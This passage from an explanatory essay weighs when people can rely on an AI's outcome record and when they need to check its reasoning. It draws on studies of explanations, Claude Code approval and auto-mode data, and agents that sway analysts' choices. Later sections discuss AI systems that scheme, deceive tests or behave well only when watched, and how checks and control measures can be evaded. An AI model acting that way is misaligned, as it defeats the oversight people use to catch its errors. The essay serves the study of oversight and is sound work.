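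The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answers more often in both cases. Explanations written by a person were no better. On the book reviews, though, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and may have learned to be wary of it.

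Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar experiment with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. High school graduates judged its answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems, half of which it had answered correctly. They knew the basics of these subjects but could seldom solve the problems themselves. Each of five groups saw something different:

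| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The full chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

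In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing an AI's full chain of thought raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It therefore helped them tell the two apart, although Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people without informing them. People still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. With only 25 people in each group, differences of up to about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

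People judged answers less accurately when they thought the explanation had helped them. When they rated the chain of thought as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They gave good ratings most often to the one-sided arguments, which another model had written after seeing the answer.

Inspecting the reasoning also has to work better than accepting every answer, which is hard when the AI is usually right. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 had been right on 90% of the problems and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Those who read the full chain of thought would have judged only 72% of the answers correctly, compared with 90% for someone who accepted them all. People would probably accept more answers from an AI they knew to be that accurate, but to do better than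 accepting everything, they would have to reject very few right answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. In their first experiment, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave them no overall advantage.

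In the second experiment, people who read long answers from the model and then searched the web to check them became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Looking for evidence is therefore not enough if people mostly find or notice evidence on one side. If the manager reads "140" first and then searches for signs of a busy November, she will probably find some. She could instead start by looking for reasons sales might be low.

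### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld argue that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer. They reviewed 29 comparisons, and in the five where explanations allowed such checking, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it did so even when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

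The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, so the results may have influenced their judgment. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed data from one of the five successes and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea more directly by varying how much work an explanation saved. People had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was correct 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

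In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw a highlighted path were less likely to accept a wrong exit. Tracing the path is much easier than solving a maze that size. In the smaller mazes, the path made no clear difference. Later experiments found that written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help either, because following them takes nearly as much effort as finding the way. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for right ones. They apparently decide whether checking is worth the effort, so an explanation has to make checking easy to help them catch errors.

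The mazes were a favorable case for finding errors by reading the reasoning, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A wrong forecast may come with an explanation that contains no false statements for a reader to catch.

Language models can sometimes give explanations that people can check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 students answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the model was right on 60% of them.

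| | Answer only | Answer with the model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the model was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the explanations did better than the model alone, and better than the 55.5% scored by students who saw explanations written by an expert. Unlike those in the 2020 experiment, the explanations helped both when the model was right and when it was wrong. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. But each group had only 20 students, and even the best group corrected no more than half of the model's errors.

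The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. Showing 27 students an explanation after the AI's answer didn't make them more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. A verbal account of shapes and positions may be hard to compare with a picture, so the students may have felt reassured without checking anything.

### Sources and proofs

A cited source lets readers check a claim without trusting whoever cited it. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader has to trust only the encyclopedia. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and helped them rely on right ones. It warns that irrelevant sources and broken links are unlikely to help.

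A highlighted passage doesn't always show whether the AI is right. In another example from Fok and Weld, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The manager's page of explanation has the same limitation. She can confirm with the weather service that it expects a cold month, and she can walk past the rival shop to see whether it has closed. Even if both claims are true, the forecast of 140 heaters could still be far too high, because the page doesn't show that they justify that number or that nothing else suggests a lower one.

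Some answers come with evidence that settles whether they are right. It can be very hard to color the points of a large network with three colors so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed coloring by looking at each connection. Such evidence makes even an adviser that is usually wrong useful. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI only 10%, but the AI's explanations always show whether its answer is right. The person can accept the AI's right answers and solve the other 90% of cases alone. If the person is still right on 80% of those, the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Without those explanations, an adviser with that record would deserve almost no weight.

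Checking an AI's reasoning may let a reader confirm that an answer is right, but not that it is wrong. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a reader can confirm this by following the AI's path to the exit. If that path hits a wall, another path may still lead out.

Computer-checked proof is the clearest case. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how plausible it sounds. If an AI fails 999 times and then produces a proof that passes, the theorem is as well established as if the AI had never failed, though its record still helps to predict how long the next proof will take.

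Whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful also stops mattering when people can check its answer directly. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, and Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons without Lean, as people do. Mathematicians can still check the finished proof line by line, and it would be just as valid if the summary bore no relation to how the model found it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that people might still want the right answer for the right reason because they also want to trust these systems on questions where nobody can check the result.

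A reader of a computer-checked proof still has to check what it proves. Suppose an AI writes the shop's ordering program and a Lean proof that no order will ever exceed 200 heaters. The manager doesn't need to read the proof or know anything about the AI's past work, but she does need to read the statement being proved. If it limits only the size of each order and the program can place several orders a day, she could still end up with 1,000 heaters. She also needs to know that the proof adds no assumptions, such as that every forecast is below 200, and that the shop runs the same program the proof covers. Once she has checked all this, she can rule out the misplaced decimal point, which she couldn't do from 300 clean orders alone. She can't learn from the proof whether customers will want 140 heaters in November, because that doesn't follow from any definition or axiom.

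## When can an outcome record replace checking the reasoning?

Before each order, the manager must therefore choose between reading the system's explanation and relying on its record. Reading takes time, and even a careful reader misses some errors. She can use a short calculation to decide when reading is worthwhile.

### A rule for when to check

Let p be the chance that an order is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss she avoids by catching it, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

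p × d × L > c

Suppose a bad order costs the shop $5,000, a check catches 60% of bad orders, and each check takes $40 of the manager's time. If 2% of orders are wrong, a check saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60 on average, so she should check. If 1% are wrong, it saves only $30, so she should rely on the record. The break-even error rate is $40 / (0.6 × $5,000), or about 1.3%.

By the rule of three, about 225 clean orders in a row would put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 1.3%. This cautious standard protects her against a record that was just lucky. If she only wants to save money on average, she can use the chance that the next order is wrong. With a uniform prior, that chance falls to 1 in 75, or 1.3%, after 73 clean orders.

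Both numbers hold only if she eventually learned how every order turned out. If her only evidence is her own checks, which miss 40% of errors, she needs 375 clean checks to be as sure as she would be with 225 known outcomes.

The rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose she wrongly rejects 2% of good orders, and each rejection costs $500 in lost sales. That adds about $10 to the cost of a check and raises the break-even error rate to 1.7%. Readers of DeepSeek-R1's full chain of thought rejected a quarter of its right answers. If she rejected good orders at that rate, false alarms would cost over $120 per check, and she would do better not to check even at an error rate of 5%.

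She should also apply the rule to each kind of order separately. A system that is wrong 1% of the time overall might be wrong 0.4% of the time on ordinary orders and 6.4% of the time on the one order in ten that is unusual. A check would then save an average of $12 on an ordinary order and $192 on an unusual one, so she should check the unusual ones. If she used the overall rate, she would never check.

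If the explanation gives her nothing she can verify, d is close to zero and reading it is a waste of time, however often the system is wrong. She would do better to reduce the loss from a bad order. If her supplier agrees to take back unsold heaters, so that a bad order costs $500 instead of $5,000, the break-even error rate rises to 13%.

### Why some random checks should continue

Once the record is good enough for the manager to stop checking every case, she should still check a few at random. She can compare the forecasts with sales figures each month, but many kinds of AI work produce no such figures. Suppose an AI approves 100 supplier invoices a month, and a $5,000 overpayment goes unnoticed unless somebody checks the invoice. If she stops checking entirely, she adds nothing more to the record, even though the system may change with every update.

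At an error rate of 0.5%, a check saves $15 on average and costs $40, so she loses $25 on each one. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, a check saves $150, and checking all 100 invoices would save the shop $11,000 a month after costs. But she can find out about the change only by checking. With ten random checks a month, she would take 3.3 months on average to find the first error, and with 20 she would take 1.7. The extra ten checks cost her a net $250 a month while the system works well. They save about $18,000 each time the error rate rises this much, provided she starts checking every invoice after the first error. The extra checks pay for themselves if such a rise happens more than once in six years.

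The checks have to be random because suspicious invoices aren't typical. If she checks only those, she will find more errors per check but won't learn how often the others are wrong. She can check every suspicious invoice plus a random sample of the rest, and count the errors in each group separately. Random selection also makes it harder for an agent to predict which cases she will review and behave well only on those.

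### Validated accuracy or explanation?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a good record is enough when nobody can explain how a system reaches its answers. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about feedback.

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that, for medical AI, validated accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody can yet fully explain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to adopt treatments that didn't work. His argument holds only if researchers can count outcomes in a proper test and later patients resemble those tested. Aspirin meets these conditions easily because researchers can see within hours whether a headache has faded, but a test that short would miss a harm that took 20 years to appear.

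In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a related view, computational reliabilism, which holds that people can be justified in trusting an opaque system if it gives correct results most of the time. They accept a history of successes and failures as evidence of this, but they also accept tests of the software, checks that its results hold up when conditions vary, and the expert knowledge behind its design. Their view therefore depends less on outcome feedback, but it assumes that the other evidence is a good guide to reliability, which someone once had to establish from outcomes. Durán and Jongsma add that a doctor needs more than a reliable result to decide what to do for a patient.

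Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterward. She disputes the common belief that understandable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted rearrest about as well as a complicated commercial system used in American courts. Rudin assumes that a record can mislead. She describes an image classifier that relied on the word "portable" printed on some X-rays, which indicated the type of machine, not the disease. Its record could have looked excellent at hospitals that used portable machines for the sickest patients.

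A test at another hospital would have exposed the flaw, as London could answer, but somebody has to think of running it, and people who can see what a model relies on will know which tests to run. Rudin's advice applies best to data with a few meaningful variables, though, and nobody has an equally capable language model that a person can read like a list of rules. The shop's sales history is that kind of data. If a formula with ten visible terms forecasts heaters as well as the opaque system, the manager should use the formula, because she can check it faster and will catch more errors.

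Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued in 2022 for supervising the process of AI systems instead of their outcomes. They propose building systems out of steps that people can understand, and rewarding good steps rather than good final results. Their proposal is aimed at work such as long-range forecasts and policy advice, where outcomes arrive too late to learn from. They also worry that a system trained only on outcomes will learn to produce results that merely look good. Their approach doesn't depend on quick feedback about outcomes, but it requires people who can tell good steps from bad ones. The steps must also be what actually produces the answer, and a model's written reasoning may not be.

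These positions conflict less than they seem to. London's is strongest where outcomes are quick and plentiful, and Stuhlmüller and Byun's is strongest where outcomes are missing but people can judge the steps. None of the four helps much when outcomes are missing and people can't judge the steps either.

### How people oversee AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents may have to decide hundreds of times a day whether to check the agent's work or trust it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it used to ask permission first, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.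 Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, rather than approving each action. This can be a good strategy if they notice trouble in time and can undo the damage. In a separate sample of agents built by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

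However, the figures don't show that the users' trust was warranted, because Anthropic didn't measure whether the unreviewed actions were correct. Users whose agents performed poorly may have quit before their 750th session, leaving mostly satisfied users in the experienced group. Some new users may also have preferred auto-approval but not yet changed the default.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors, either. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users had enough help to continue alone.

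Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to showing that more trust was justified. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic's employees aren't typical users of its tools, and an agent can succeed at a task and still do harm along the way.

People also seem to check less where errors are more likely. For the customers' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users, who give agents more independence, may take on more of the complex tasks.

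### What people catch when they approve each step

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, and described an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 999 commands in 1,000 are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether people are checking, somebody has to plant an error and see whether they catch it.

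Partway through a programming session, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers a permission request for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

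These catch rates are estimates of d, so they show when an approval is worth the user's time. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and would cost $20,000. The expected loss is then $2 per command, while reading a request for ten seconds costs 17 cents at $60 an hour.

| Who checks the command | Dangerous commands caught | Average saving per command |
|---|---|---|
| A person early in a session | 17% | 34 cents |
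| A person after 50 or more requests | 5% | 10 cents |
| The automatic check | 89% | $1.78 |
| A person in addition to the automatic check | 0.6% more | 1 cent |

With these numbers, a person's check is worthwhile early in the session but not later. The last row is so low because people caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check had missed, or 5%, well below the 13.6% that people caught overall. The commands that got past the automatic check were apparently hard for people to catch as well, so a second check added less than you would expect from people's overall catch rate.

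The experiment is limited because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing.

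Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation that auto mode resists attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This reduces L in the rule, so it works even if both the person and the automatic check miss the attack. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

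New sessions now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The share of sessions that run without manual approval therefore no longer shows how many users decided to trust the agent.

### The cost of reviewing agents' work

Programmers appear to look harder at plans than at single commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan covers many actions, so an error in it does more damage, and a single check can prevent that damage. But users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

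People often give even plans only a quick look. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. That can be reasonable under the checking rule. One of them spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the finished code line by line. Another skipped a section of a plan and lost 30 minutes during deployment that reading it would have saved.

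Felder and colleagues then built a tool that divides a plan into parts and shows the assumptions behind it. The 16 developers who tried it focused more of their changes on what the software should do and how to verify it, and reported feeling more in control, but they also took longer. The tool seems to raise both d and c, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad plan would do.

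Review already takes up a large share of people's time. One study that Felder and colleagues cite found that programmers spent 22.4% of their sessions with an AI assistant verifying its output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees use interactively worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead build tools to monitor the agents. Waiting for people also slows the work, and *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input.

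People who can't read everything need to know which checks work, and they may not. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), 527 researchers each described one occasion when they used AI to write code. About 53% said they ran the code to see whether it was acceptable. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% said they asked another person to review the code. Their confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task. Code that runs can still give a wrong answer, and scientists often write code because they don't know what the answer should be.

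Having the AI check its own work doesn't solve the problem. *Position* argues that when an AI writes both a program and its tests, the tests aren't independent evidence, because the same misunderstanding of the request can appear in both. The user then has to check whether the tests capture what they wanted. If the manager's system misreads "heaters" as including spare parts, its program may pass every test because the tests contain the same mistake.

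### When outcomes are late, rare or impossible to score

Suppose the manager asks an AI whether to open a second shop and won't learn for years whether its advice was good. At one such decision every five years, she would need 1,125 years to collect 225 outcomes.

Some decisions can't produce an outcome record even in principle. An analyst often has to choose between two defensible methods, and no later event will show that one was right. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume the expert still makes such choices when an AI agent does the rest of the work. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professional analysts. Each analyzed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined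 which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

The analysts went along with the agent on the four analytical choices 86% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations just from which way the agent had leaned on those choices, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. So the agent may have influenced the recommendations mostly through the analytical choices that led to them.

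The analysts' accounts would not have revealed this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They did not necessarily make mistakes, since both options were defensible every time. But a coin flip decided most of the analysis, and if thousands of analysts use the same agent, its preferences could bias all their conclusions in the same direction. An organization could detect this influence by having some analysts make the key choices before they consult the agent.

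Scientific research by AI agents can usually be checked in principle, but often not in practice. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out at least part of the research process. Developers released the code for 83% of the systems, but released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Ding and colleagues rank formal proofs as the strongest kind of evidence, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical experiments. They rank human judgment much lower and an AI model's opinion last. They cite a chemistry project in which GPT-4, used as a grader, couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

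### Deferring to AI on work that nobody can check

AI developers may face this problem on a much larger scale. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the dangers of powerful AI and choosing a strategy. He expects avoiding such deference to become increasingly impractical as AI improves, but warns that deferring in a rush would be very risky. Much of the work is open-ended and gives poor feedback. If an AI proposes a way to make its successors trustworthy, people may be unable to judge the proposal, and a failure could be catastrophic.

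Greenblatt recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because he thinks weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme (secretly work against their developers). People could also defer on some tasks and keep others, such as strategic choices, for themselves. He mainly hopes that the first systems, though imperfect, will be trustworthy and wise enough to make their successors more so, with each generation correcting the faults of the one before.

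Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that AI systems would manage the risks at over 90% if they get a good start, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. But he acknowledges that it may be hard to tell whether a system is good enough. He also mostly sets aside cases where the systems are schemers or behave differently when they recognize a test, which are the cases where a clean record would be least informative.

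Nobody can keep an outcome record for this kind of work before relying on it, so the argument depends on whether success at checkable tasks carries over. Skeptics argue that if people can't tell good arguments from bad ones on some question, an AI that learns from their ratings will learn to give them arguments they like. Suppose a foundation wrongly expects a technology to be decades away, and its judges always give prizes to essays that support this view. An AI trained on those prizes would become better at reassuring the foundation rather than correcting it.

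One approach is to train the AI on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and rely on its skill and honesty carrying over to other questions. Skill may well carry over to some extent, since reasoning that helps with one subject often helps with another. Honesty is less certain to carry over, because a system whose goal is to be helpful can have the same record on checkable tasks as one whose only goal is to score well.

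Another proposal is to extend trust in small steps. People would first make sure that an AI can be trusted with three months of work. That AI would then help build and check one that can do six months of work, and so on. Each system would have to judge only a slightly more capable one. Ten doublings would extend the length of the work from three months to 256 years.

Critics object that small risks add up. If each step has an independent 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that all ten steps succeed is only about 60%. Supporters reply that trustworthy systems would look for such errors and correct them, so the risk might shrink at later steps. But this requires the first system to be trustworthy, and people have to establish that themselves. Several systems that can each do three months of work also may not be able to judge six months of work, because some problems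 can't be divided into shorter ones.

If developers train a system until a test for deception no longer detects anything, they may have taught it to deceive in ways the test misses. It is safer to discard a system that fails, train another by a different method and test that one, because this puts less pressure on the system to evade the test. But after enough attempts, the system that passes may still be deceptive in a way the test can't detect.

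For now, success at checkable tasks is some evidence of ability on uncheckable ones and much weaker evidence of good intentions. People can strengthen the evidence by making the checkable tasks more like the real work. They might give an AI old research questions whose answers experts know but the AI could not have learned, or ask it to forecast the early stages of a long project. For the second shop, the manager could ask it to predict the rent, the cost of fitting out and the number of visitors in the first month. If the predictions are badly wrong, she can stop before she has lost much. If they are right, she has a better reason to continue, though she still doesn't know whether the shop will be profitable in five years.

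### Which conditions favor the record?

The reasons for and against relying on a record often conflict. A manager deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease could face a large loss that she can't undo, which is a reason to check the AI's reasoning, but she may be unable to verify any of its advice. If neither the record nor a check is good enough, she should look for a smaller or more reversible option, such as a one-year lease, before deciding how far to trust the AI.

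| Condition | Favors relying on the record | Favors checking the reasoning or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Outcomes arrive within days or weeks | Outcomes take years or never arrive |
| Similarity of cases | The next case resembles those in the record, and the system hasn't changed | The case is unusual, or the system is new or recently updated |
| Size of loss | An error costs little compared with a check | Even a rare error would cost more than many checks |
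| Reversibility | Somebody can undo the decision cheaply | Nobody can undo it |
| Incentive to mislead | The adviser gains nothing by seeming more reliable than it is | The adviser might behave well only when watched, so checks should be unpredictable and use evidence it doesn't control |
| Ease of checking | Checks are slow, miss most errors or reject many right answers | A quick check exposes most errors |
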